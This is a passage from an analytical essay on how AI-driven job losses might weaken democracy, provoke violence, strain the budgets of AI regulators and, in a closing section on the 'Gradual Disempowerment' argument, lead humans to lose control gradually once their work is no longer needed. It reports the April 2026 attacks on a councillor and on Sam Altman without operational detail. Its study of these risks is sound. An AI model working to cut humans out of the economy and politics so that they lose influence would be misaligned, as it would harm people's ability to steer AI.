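Government policy may have mattered as much as the slump. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared about a thousand German districts over four elections from 1930 to 1933. The Nazis did better where spending cuts and tax increases had been larger. This suggests that both an economic shock and the government's response to it can drive voters to extremes.

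Democracy survived the Depression in some countries. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that far-right movements did better in European countries where the slump lasted longer. They also found larger effects in countries that had become democracies only recently, a group that included Germany but not Britain or the United States.

More reassuringly, democracy survived in Greece and Spain after 2008, although unemployment rose above 25 percent in both countries, which is higher than even Amodei forecasts for the United States. Greek voters put Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, into parliament in 2012, and new parties broke up the old party system in Spain. But both countries kept holding free elections, and governments that lost them left office. In 2020 a Greek court convicted Golden Dawn's leaders of running a criminal organisation.

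Greece and Spain had advantages that a country hit by AI might lack. They belonged to the European Union, which lent Greece enormous sums in return for severe spending cuts. Their workers could also reasonably expect jobs to come back once the economy recovered. People might be less patient if AI had taken the jobs for good. Even so, mass unemployment on the scale that Amodei fears does not by itself bring down an established democracy within a few years.

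### Why hardship does not always radicalise people

Some political scientists think culture explains support for the radical right better than economics does. *Exposure to asylum seekers and changing support for the radical right*, a study of the Netherlands, cites Hainmueller and Hopkins, who reviewed about 100 studies and concluded that people's attitudes to immigration depend more on fears about its cultural effects than on fears for their own income. Voters who dislike immigration are more likely to choose radical-right parties. On this view, a government that kept everyone in work might still face a strong radical right.

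Anelli and colleagues tested this by accounting for people's views on immigration, their traditionalism and their fear of losing status, and the effect of robots remained. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because economic trouble may change people's cultural attitudes. Someone who loses a job may come to resent immigrants, and a survey would then record a cultural motive for a vote that resulted from the layoff. Autor and colleagues discuss a related theory, in which a shock leads people to identify less with their class and more with their nation or ethnic group, and politicians can then benefit by encouraging the change.

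Loss of status may also be part of the connection. The political scientists Gidron and Hall found that people who feel their social standing has fallen are more likely to support the radical right, and that this feeling predicts support better than their actual economic position does. AI could be especially damaging to status, because a translator or programmer who loses work to it loses both an income and the respect that came with a rare skill. Replacing the income would not restore that respect.

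The way economics and immigration combine may also vary by region. *The Costs of Austerity*, which examines Central and Eastern Europe, notes that most research concerns Western Europe. It is unclear whether explanations based on high unemployment and high immigration apply in countries where many workers have emigrated instead.

Welfare payments could soften the political reaction, but they were evidently not enough to prevent it in many regions exposed to Chinese imports, which moved away from the political centre despite receiving more money from government programmes. Autor and colleagues suspect that the payments may even have added to the conflict. Local tax revenue fell just as more people needed support, and racial groups may have come to see each other as competitors for public money.

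Colantone is more hopeful about automation than about trade. He told Bocconi University that import competition destroyed whole industrial districts, whereas robots make the firms that adopt them more successful, and governments can tax those firms to help the people who lose out. Governments could tax profitable AI companies for the same purpose, but the money would be available only if the companies paid tax in the country where the jobs disappear.

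People who lose their jobs may also withdraw from politics, but the evidence is mixed. People exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics, which might make them less likely to vote. But Autor and colleagues found that turnout rose in places exposed to Chinese imports. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a region's turnout can rise even if its unemployed residents stop voting, provided enough of their neighbours start.

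Withdrawal from politics would make riots and election victories by radicals less likely, but it could still weaken democracy. Politicians have less reason to listen to people who do not vote, and AI companies would face less pressure from the public.

### Does expecting job losses already lower trust?

AI has not yet caused large job losses, but many people believe that it will. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) tested whether this belief alone affects how people see democracy. It first used survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought AI replaced more human work than it created. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy, and less politically engaged with technology, than those who expected new jobs. The difference remained after controlling for people's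 politics, background and attitudes to technology.

The survey cannot show which attitude came first, since people who distrust their government may also expect the worst from AI. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, one with 1,202 people in the UK and one with 1,200 in the US. Each participant read a randomly assigned text that presented AI either as replacing human labour or as creating jobs. Because assignment was random, any later difference between the groups should come from the text. Participants who read about AI replacing labour reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. A smaller US experiment with 400 people, described in a preprint of the paper, had found the same pattern.

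The paper's abstract doesn't mention a neutral group that read about something else, so the result is only a difference between people who read a gloomy text and people who read a cheerful one. If the gloomy group averaged 4 out of 10 on trust and the cheerful group 5, the gloomy text might have lowered trust by a point, or the cheerful text's optimism about AI might equally have raised it by a point. A neutral group would have shown which text made the difference. This matters for the chain from job losses to existential risk because talk of job losses harms democracy only in the first case.

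Attitudes measured in the experiments just after people read a text may be gone a week later. The experiments show that people connect AI's effect on jobs with the health of democracy when someone draws their attention to it, but they cannot show that years of news about layoffs would lower trust by a similar amount. The effect might wear off as people got used to the news, or it might accumulate. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* acknowledges that the experiments also don't explain why people make the connection.

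If the effect is real and lasting, the political damage could start before the economic shock does. Raff told the university that public debate focused heavily on job losses could have unintended side effects for democracy. The authors suggest telling people that AI's future is still open and that democratic choices can shape it. That message could help if it is true and people can see their governments making such choices. If jobs disappeared anyway, the reassurance might reduce trust in government more than the original warnings would.

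Another experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), did include a control group. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, while the control group read none. Everyone could then choose a petition to support on Change.org. The discussion paper has not been peer reviewed.

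Two-thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to step in. The pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Yet Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to act. Participants who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Because neither statement was pessimistic, this does not show that warnings about lost jobs make people passive. The statements also pulled opinions together, because the pessimistic one had more effect on optimists and the optimistic one on pessimists. This is the opposite of the polarisation that the chain predicts, at least while most people still have their jobs.

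In the same experiment, about 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. Since so few followed through on something as easy as clicking a link, survey answers are weak evidence that people would join a radical movement or take part in violence.

Concern about AI may not favour the right either. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Participants introduced to generative AI became no more worried about their own jobs and felt more positive about the technology, but they placed themselves further to the left and supported progressive social policies more. They seem to have been thinking about society as a whole rather than themselves.

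Voters may also blame the wrong cause for their losses. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier automation mostly affected middle-skilled workers, and that populist parties blamed these workers' losses on trade and migrants. In the paper's November 2023 survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, the largest group, at 37.5 percent, expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only firms. This group was more likely than people with a favourable view of AI to want AI taxed and regulated, but also to want less immigration.

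In the United States, that group was also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. ChatGPT came out two years after that election, so beliefs about generative AI cannot have caused those votes. But the votes may show which politicians could most easily win these voters over. If politicians directed the anger at immigrants again, AI could destabilise politics without creating any pressure to control AI.

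### Could AI job losses lead to violence?

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has proposed a theory of how AI could create the conditions for political violence. Most research on AI and terrorism asks how terrorists might use AI. He is more interested in what AI does to people who may never use it for an attack, and he sorts their grievances into three kinds:

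- Economic grievances concern who pays for AI and who profits. They include lost jobs, the concentration of wealth in a few companies, and the demands that data centres make on local electricity and water.
- Grievances about state and institutional power arise when governments fail to control AI, or use it to watch or kill people. He also includes the fear that AI will destroy civilisation, because people who hold it may decide that no institution is going to prevent it.
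- Social and personal grievances include the loss of community or identity, and direct harm that an AI system does to someone or to a person close to them.

Veilleux-Lepage argues that an "accountability gap" connects them. AI systems can harm people without anyone clearly deciding to. For example, a company's software makes a worker redundant, although no executive singled her out. An algorithm rejects a benefits claim because of choices that programmers made months earlier, when they knew nothing about the claimant. People in this position have nobody obvious to complain to. He thinks some of them will turn on whoever or whatever they can see, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a data centre.

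He thinks rapid change makes this worse, because courts, labour laws and retraining schemes take years to adapt, and people who see no legitimate way to get redress are more likely to consider violence. He said at an event in Washington in July 2026 that technology executives add to the danger when they present AI as unstoppable and certain to change everything, according to The National.

Veilleux-Lepage says he has not tested this theory against representative data. He also acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the anxieties he describes, but only a few have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He explains this by arguing that grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and that an angry person becomes an attacker only after further steps. The theory therefore helps describe who might become violent, but it doesn't estimate how many people will.

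The accountability gap could also reduce violence. Veilleux-Lepage notes that research on political violence has found people mobilise more easily against someone they can name. If AI makes blame hard to assign, fewer people might act on their anger. His theory holds only if they find a substitute target. The gap also isn't unique to AI. When Chinese imports closed furniture factories, no one person was clearly to blame, and the people who lost their jobs mostly expressed their anger by voting.

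### The attacks of April 2026

Two attacks in April 2026 brought these questions into the news. Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a local data-centre project, woke after midnight on 6 April to find that someone had fired 13 rounds into his home. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers".

Four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then walked to OpenAI's headquarters. According to the federal complaint, he told security staff he meant to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Investigators say he was carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. They also found writings warning that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

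No court had established the facts of either case when Veilleux-Lepage wrote about them. If the reports are accurate, neither attack shows that losing a job to AI radicalises people. The note in Indianapolis was about data centres, and the suspect in San Francisco apparently feared extinction. The San Francisco case suggests that fear of an existential catastrophe can lead to violence without an economic shock, a connection that the four-link chain leaves out.

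A later case is no clearer. According to The National, the US Department of Justice says opposition to AI data centres was one of several motives behind a foiled plan to attack a martial-arts event at the White House in June 2026. Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned at the July event against treating ordinary opponents of data centres as extremists. Most opponents of AI are peaceful, and governments that treat them as a threat could convince some of them that peaceful protest is useless.

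### The machine-breakers

The best-known cases of violence after workers lost work to machines are two centuries old. In 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing the knitting frames that threatened their trade, destroying nearly 1,000 in the first three months. They were skilled workers with few legal ways to protect their livelihoods, because Parliament had banned trade unions and most of them could not vote.

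In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers attacked threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. Bad harvests and low poor relief also made that winter miserable, so historians have disagreed about how far the machines were to blame. Caprettini and Voth tested this in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), using newspaper advertisements to identify parishes where farmers had adopted threshers. Riots were much more likely in those parishes. The result held when they used the local soil's suitability for wheat as an instrument for adoption, since threshers were mostly useful for wheat. Of all the research on economic shocks, this study comes closest to showing that labour-saving machines can cause violence.

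The riots also had some success, since threshing machines later spread more slowly in the counties where labourers had broken them. But neither movement brought down the government. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. Veilleux-Lepage writes that the violence seems to have receded where regulation and welfare were eventually introduced. Historians dispute this, and repression or new jobs may also explain the decline.

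The machine-breakers also attacked frames and threshers that stood in local workshops and barns, and they often knew who owned them. An illustrator who loses her clients to AI has no such machine to break, because the model runs in data centres that may be on another continent.

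## How could economic disruption weaken the regulators of AI?

An economic shock could make AI more dangerous, even without riots, by leaving governments less able to supervise AI companies. Tax revenue might fall while welfare costs rose, and politicians might have little time for anything except unemployment. Governments might come to depend on AI companies for growth, and those companies would have more money to lobby and to hire away officials. Voters might also trust the government too little to support new rules.

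Economic disruption may not weaken AI regulators. Governments founded several of the strongest financial regulators in response to economic crises. Some governments loosened their AI rules in 2026, before AI had caused large job losses, so regulation can weaken for other reasons.

### Falling revenue from taxes on work

Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing work. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). The share is lower for the American public sector as a whole, because states and cities also tax sales and property. In the UK, taxes on wages bring in about half of all tax revenue. That share is calculated from figures in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) by the OBR, the country's official budget forecaster: wages make up 40 percent of GDP, the government takes 46 percent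 of them, and total tax is 38 percent of GDP.

If AI does work that people used to do, the income from that work goes to the AI's owners, and most governments tax that income more lightly than wages. The Office for Budget Responsibility considered a fall in wages from 40 percent of British GDP to 20 percent by 2075. The government would lose the 46 percent it collects in tax on those wages, or 9.2 points of GDP. If the same income became profit, taxed at 27 percent, the government would get 5.4 points back. Tax revenue would be lower by nearly 4 points of GDP, or more than £100 billion a year in an economy of today's size.

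A government could raise the tax rate on wages, but the revenue this could bring in is limited. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models an economy in which a share *α* of national income goes to the owners of capital and the rest, 1 − *α*, goes to workers. Even a 100 percent tax on wages could not raise more than 1 − *α* of national income, and people would stop working long before the rate got that high. As *α* approaches 1, the largest share of national income that a government can raise from labour approaches zero.

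Government spending would rise at the same time, because more people would need support. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) hosted in December 2025, where about 50 economists, officials and AI experts discussed this. The participants assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, and compared slow adoption with fast adoption. In both cases they expected less tax revenue from wages and higher social spending. They doubted that higher taxes on company profits would fill the gap, since companies can move their profits abroad. The IMF does not present the participants' judgements about these imagined futures as forecasts.

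So far the tax base has held up. Income tax and social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in many countries between 2023 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Revenue measures*, and wages rose faster than prices in 35 of the 38 OECD countries in 2025 (RegFollower, 2026). Workers' share of British national income has also been stable since the mid-1980s, through the arrival of computers and the internet. The OBR calls its scenario highly stylised and places it at the upper end of what economists have considered. Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that worry about the tax base is probably overstated and that governments should not redesign their taxes because of it. OpenAI, by contrast, warns in a policy paper that AI could erode the revenue that pays for social security and health care, according to a summary in PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise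 the tax base*.

The OBR's scenario also assumes that AI leaves GDP unchanged. If AI made the economy about 11 percent bigger than it would otherwise be, the government would collect as much money as before, even at the lower rate. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or only about 2 percent in total. But AI capable enough to halve the share of income going to wages would probably add much more. Governments could also tax consumption. Korinek and Lockwood recommend this for as long as people do most of the consuming, because a tax on spending falls on income from both wages and profits.

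The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a poorer government would have a weaker AI regulator, because such a regulator costs very little. If the UK employed 1,000 people to supervise AI at £150,000 each, including computers and offices, the bill would be £150 million, or less than 0.15% of the revenue lost in the OBR's scenario. Governments that need savings do often cut every department by a similar percentage, and a small technical agency has few defenders. But such cuts are a political choice, and a government could avoid them by charging AI companies for their supervision, as many countries do with banks.

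The budget pressure would also be worst in countries whose regulators matter less for existential risk. Participants in the IMF workshop expected it to be most severe in countries that buy AI services from abroad, because they would lose the wages without receiving the profits. The regulators that matter most for existential risk are those with authority over the companies building the most capable systems. Most of these companies are in the United States, where the taxable profits would be too.

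Governments were already short of money before AI displaced many workers. Public debt has risen sharply across rich countries, and revenue is not keeping pace with spending on interest, ageing populations and defence, according to the OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026). If governments cut regulators' budgets in the next few years, these older pressures will be a more likely cause than AI.

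### A crisis that takes up politicians' time

Legislatures can pass only a few major laws a year, and ministers can manage only a few emergencies. With millions of people out of work, politicians would concentrate on benefits, retraining and the next election. A bill requiring AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities could wait for years, even if nobody in the legislature opposed it.

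Something like this happened to American climate policy after the 2008 financial crisis. The House of Representatives passed a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions in June 2009, when unemployment was above 9 percent. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010, the same month President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law reforming American finance. Congress had acted on the industry that caused the crisis but not on the slower danger of climate change. The recession was only one reason the climate bill failed, since senators from coal and oil states would have resisted it in good times too.

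Unlike climate change, AI would itself be the cause of the jobs crisis, so a crisis would probably draw attention to AI companies. But politicians might focus on protecting jobs rather than on preventing catastrophes. Laws that tax automation or require notice before layoffs give regulators no information about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer could shut it down.

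Political attention can settle on one part of AI policy. In 2026, the best-known local disputes were about data centres, which need land, water and electricity. Forty-three American cities voted to restrict them, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These votes may slow construction, but a city council has no say over how a company trains or tests a model. Still, some of the winning candidates in November also talked about inequality and human extinction, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

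It is hard to tell how much attention voters pay to AI. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported shortly before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their vote. Yet in an exit poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The two results may be compatible, because a voter who ranks prices first and AI sixth may still call AI and data centres a major factor when asked only about them. A jobs crisis would test which result better predicts what politicians do.

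### Depending on the companies one regulates

A government that relies on an industry for growth has a reason to regulate it lightly. In the United States, AI has become a major driver of the stock market, as Gold reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, became the first company worth $5 trillion. Many Americans hold their retirement savings in shares, so millions of people would notice if a regulator caused share prices to fall by delaying the release of a major model.

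A government can also come to depend on AI companies for tax revenue. In the OBR's scenario, wages would provide about a quarter of British tax revenue instead of half, and taxes on profits would provide a larger share. If a few AI companies earned much of that profit, any rule that reduced their sales would also reduce the money available for hospitals and pensions. The dependence would be greatest after large job losses, when the government most needed money to support the unemployed.

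California may be closest to this position. Several leading AI companies are based there, and the state was early to pass laws on advanced AI. It also relies heavily on income tax from high earners, whose incomes rise and fall with the stock market. Like almost every American state, it has to balance its budget each year, so it cannot simply borrow to replace the tax revenue it would lose in a crash. California therefore has more reason than the federal government to worry about what its AI rules might cost.

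A crash would also strain national budgets. The IMF's fiscal report of April 2026 lists a fall in the value of AI-related assets among the risks to public finances, according to RegFollower's summary. Governments sometimes respond to an industry's troubles by relaxing its rules. In the early 1980s, high interest rates made many American savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders) insolvent. Closing them would have been expensive, so Congress and the regulators let them make riskier investments, hoping they would recover. Many lost even more, and the clean-up eventually cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. A government whose economy depended on struggling AI companies might similarly let them skip slow and costly safety work.

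But governments do sometimes give up revenue to prevent harm. From 2027, British shops will not be allowed to sell tobacco to anyone born after 2008. Partly because of this ban, the Office for Budget Responsibility expects tobacco duty to fall from 0.2 percent of GDP to almost nothing over the following decades. Tobacco was easier to act on than AI would be, because the revenue is small and will disappear slowly, and the harm is proven. Depending on AI can also make a government more careful. If much of the economy ran on a few AI models, a serious failure would be a national disaster, so ministers would have a strong reason to inspect those models. Governments also depend on banks and nuclear power stations, and they regulate both closely.

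### Lobbying and hiring

AI companies and their investors became major political donors in 2026. They gave mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest two networks wanted opposite things:

| Network | What it wants | Spending on the 2026 elections | Candidates for Congress it backed who won |
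|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules instead of state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's funders include investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. So the AI industry paid for both sides of the debate over its regulation, and the side asking for more regulation spent slightly more. Industry money also flows through other channels. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mostly to help Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and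 Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*.

Leading the Future's success rate overstates its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, which, as Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* explains, required large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone does not explain the result. The network also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

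The money may matter more after the election. To become law, a federal bill has to pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a presidential veto. Opponents can block it at any of these steps. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to the 60-vote requirement. Since there is no comprehensive federal AI law to repeal, companies that want to avoid regulation only need Congress to do nothing. The donations may also deter legislators who saw what happened to Bores from writing similar bills, and voting records would not show this effect.

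This money came from people who had become rich through technology and from an investment boom that was creating construction jobs, not from job losses. Large-scale displacement of workers could produce far more. Americans earn more than $11 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and if AI companies captured 1 percent of that by selling replacements for workers, they would receive over $100 billion a year. The two networks' combined spending in 2026 was about a thousandth of that. A crash would reduce political spending, because donors whose shares had collapsed would have less to give.

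Companies can also weaken a regulator by hiring its staff. Testing an advanced AI model takes people who could build one. The ordinary US federal pay scale is capped just below $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay senior researchers several times as much. This problem exists even without an economic shock. Mass layoffs might even ease it by making secure government jobs attractive to programmers, although the few specialists who understand the newest models would probably still have better offers.

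Governments can choose to pay regulatory staff more. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress exempted the federal banking regulators from the normal pay scale so that they could compete with other employers for staff. An AI regulator could have the same exemption, especially if fees from AI companies covered the salaries.

### Distrust of government

The experiments described earlier suggest that people who think AI replaces workers may come to trust democracy less. Widespread distrust could make AI rules harder to pass, because voters might see a new agency as another body that wastes money or serves the powerful. Politicians and companies could also exploit this distrust. In an advertisement against Bores, Leading the Future said his law would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats".

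Distrust could also affect how people respond to warnings. Suppose ministers spent years telling workers that AI would create plenty of new jobs, and it did not. If the same ministers later announced that a model was dangerous and had to be withdrawn, many people might not believe them, and a company that wanted to resist the withdrawal would find allies.

Polls do not yet show distrust of government turning into opposition to AI rules. In September 2025, 80 percent of American adults told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed the technology down. The question was easy to agree with, because it combined safety with data security and mentioned no drawback except slower development. Still, the result would be surprising if distrust of government made people reject regulation in general. Pew found almost the same level of concern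 about AI among Republicans and Democrats. Many people evidently distrust technology companies too, and may want the government to restrain those companies even if they have a low opinion of the government.

Enforcing AI rules may also depend less on public trust than enforcement in other areas does. A vaccination campaign fails if millions of people refuse to take part, but an AI regulator mainly needs compliance from the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, and courts that will punish them if they don't comply. Distrust would be more damaging if people also came to distrust the courts, or if elected leaders used public distrust as a reason to ignore court rulings.

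### Why some crises created regulators

The Great Depression and the 2008 financial crisis both led to stronger regulation. The US stock market crashed in 1929, and in 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police it. Mendonca and Baily describe how, before 2008, responsibility for American finance was spread over many agencies, none of which could see the whole system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up a council to watch for dangers to the system and a bureau to protect consumers. Regulators in the US and abroad then spent years making the largest banks hold enough capital and long-term debt to fail safely. American bank failures fell sharply after these reforms, though the economic recovery must have helped.

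The same financial crisis also led governments to cut other regulators' budgets. From 2010 the British government reduced funding for the Environment Agency and for the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces, to reduce its deficit. Meanwhile it created a new financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, which began work in 2013. All these regulators faced the same economy and the same government, so something other than the size of the shock must explain why the government treated them differently.

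One likely explanation is that the public blamed banks for the crisis, while nobody thought that factories or water companies had caused it. In the United States, Senate hearings in the early 1930s exposed how leading bankers had enriched themselves and misled investors, which helped lead to the creation of the SEC. Another likely explanation is that the Financial Conduct Authority charges the firms it supervises, so cutting its budget would have saved taxpayers nothing, whereas the Environment Agency depended heavily on government grants.

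Political control also mattered. Democrats had large majorities in Congress in both 1934 and early 2010. After they lost the House in November 2010, Republicans used the annual budget process to try to restrain the agencies writing the Dodd-Frank rules. The new consumer bureau was harder to restrain this way because the Federal Reserve, the central bank, funded it without a yearly vote.

AI regulators have some of the same advantages. People would blame AI companies for job losses if they could tell that AI had caused them, and the companies could afford to pay for their own supervision. But in 1934 and 2010 the financial industry was also weak, because banks had needed rescuing and their leaders could not dictate terms. A crash in AI shares might likewise leave AI companies needing public money, and a government could demand strict oversight in return. Mass job losses, however, would happen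 because AI was working well, so the companies would be richer and more influential than ever when politicians tried to restrain them.

Reform was also slow in these cases. Almost five years passed between the 1929 crash and the creation of the SEC, and nearly two between the failure of Lehman Brothers and Dodd-Frank, many of whose detailed rules came later. AI systems can change a great deal in that time. The new agencies also dealt with the kind of harm that had just occurred. A jobs crisis could well produce a strong regulator of workplace automation, but it would lower existential risk only if it also had power over how companies build and test advanced models.

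### AI regulation in 2026

Governments both loosened and tightened their oversight of AI in 2026. The White House agreed to a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the European Union postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. But the EU also gained new enforcement powers under the act, and Illinois passed a law on audits of AI companies. California's laws on advanced AI were in place, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into the industry.

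These measures affect different dangers, so counting them would be misleading. The duties the EU postponed mostly concern how businesses and public bodies use AI on people. Its new powers cover the developers of general-purpose models, which include the most capable systems. European workers and borrowers must therefore wait longer for protection, but the part of the law most relevant to existential risk has become easier to enforce.

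In the United States, the states have done more than Congress to regulate AI. Their laws give regulators information they would not otherwise have, but Congress could override them with a much weaker law. The Trump administration and much of the industry want a single federal framework in place of state rules. The midterm elections may have made an override harder, because the new House will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of the California and Colorado laws.

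### Did job losses weaken any of these rules?

Job losses are unlikely to have caused any of the loosening of AI rules in 2026. American unemployment was about 4 percent at the end of the year, and the clearest possible sign of displacement was slower hiring of young people in some occupations. Lost wage taxes did not force governments to relax the rules either. In spring 2026, British forecasters lowered their estimate of receipts from income tax and National Insurance on wages in 2025–26 by £1.5 billion, according to Ross Martin's *Spring Forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026). But they attributed this to weaker-than-expected labour-market data, and the sum is far too small to determine whether a country can afford an AI regulator.

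Rivalry with China, political belief and lobbying explain more of the push for lighter AI rules than economic disruption does. Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. The Trump administration also prefers light regulation on principle, and the companies that benefit have paid to promote that view. These causes reinforce one another, so it is hard to measure how much each matters. Leading the Future's advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, promoted American technology investment as a way to "defeat China" and did not mention AI. In Europe, supporters of delaying the rules pointed to the cost for businesses and to technical standards that were not ready. Fear of falling behind economically did play a part there, but Europe's slow growth began before today's AI.

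An economic shock could still have a larger effect later by strengthening arguments that politicians already use. The advertisement against Bores claimed that regulating AI would "cost New York jobs". That is an ordinary campaign line when unemployment is 4 percent, but voters might find it much more persuasive at 12 percent, even if AI had caused the unemployment, because AI companies could promise new investment to any state that left them alone. Other voters would demand stricter rules. Economic discontent, including worry about technology's effect on jobs, already outweighed much of the industry's money in November, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

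## How could humans lose control gradually once their work is no longer needed?

The direct route from lost jobs to catastrophe is that people lose influence because nobody needs their work, and this requires no crash or political crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the group's position paper, is named after this process and describes it in full. It can happen even if AI systems do what their owners ask and firms, governments and consumers each do what makes sense for themselves.

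### The argument in seven premises

Kulveit and colleagues present six claims, which rest on some forecasts about AI. The argument is easier to check with those forecasts written out as premises of their own:

1. The economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. This is an empirical claim. There have been terrible exceptions, but people today are on average much richer and longer-lived than people two centuries ago.
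2. These systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Historians can test this too. But nobody has ever seen a society that did not need people, so it is hard to say how much each part contributes.
3. AI will do nearly all of that work and thinking better or more cheaply than people. This is a forecast, and the job losses seen so far fall far short of it.
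4. Firms and states that keep humans in place anyway will lose to rivals that do not. History offers some support, but the premise assumes that humans add little by staying and that no law protects their role.
5. Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less well. This is mostly assumed, and the closest evidence comes from countries that live on oil.
6. Losses in one of the three systems will spread to the others faster than the others can repair them. Kulveit and colleagues give examples of harm spreading, but examples cannot show that it would usually outrun repair.
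7. People will be unable to win their influence back. This is also assumed, and without it the outcome would be very bad but not existential.

The conclusion follows only if all seven steps are true. Suppose someone accepts the first two and thinks each of the other five has an 80% chance of being true if the steps before it are. They would then give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance. That would still be an enormous risk, but it shows that a person can think every step is likely and still think the conclusion is probably false.

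### Why being needed gives people power

Kulveit and colleagues point out that pay for human labour has made up around 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms pay people because they need their work, and what people buy with that pay determines what firms produce. If that income went to the owners of AI instead, firms would produce what the owners wanted.

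People could lose their economic leverage, the power that their work and taxes give them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of which depend on people working. If a third of the workers go on strike, the government loses about 27 units. If meeting their demands would cost 15 units, it saves money by giving in. Now suppose that AI does most of the work and only 30 units depend on people. The same strike costs the government only 10 units, so it saves money by waiting out the strike instead of meeting the same demands.

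Growth would weaken the strikers further. If AI had meanwhile tripled the government's revenue to 300 units, the government would lose only 10 of them and might hardly notice.

The share of revenue can understate workers' leverage, though. If the strikers included the technicians who keep the power stations running, their strike would stop the AI systems too, and the government could lose nearly all its revenue. Leverage depends on what else stops when people stop working, so some people might keep a great deal of it long after most had lost their jobs. Everyone else would then depend on those few being willing to use it on their behalf.

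Even workers who are needed can lack power. Migrants do roughly nine-tenths of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they cannot vote, and they risk deportation if they strike. Employers there need migrants as a group but can easily replace any one of them.

The argument instead requires that people rarely keep power for long when nobody needs them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive governments in Europe partly to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Britain fits this account. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men and drawing women into munitions factories during the First World War, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

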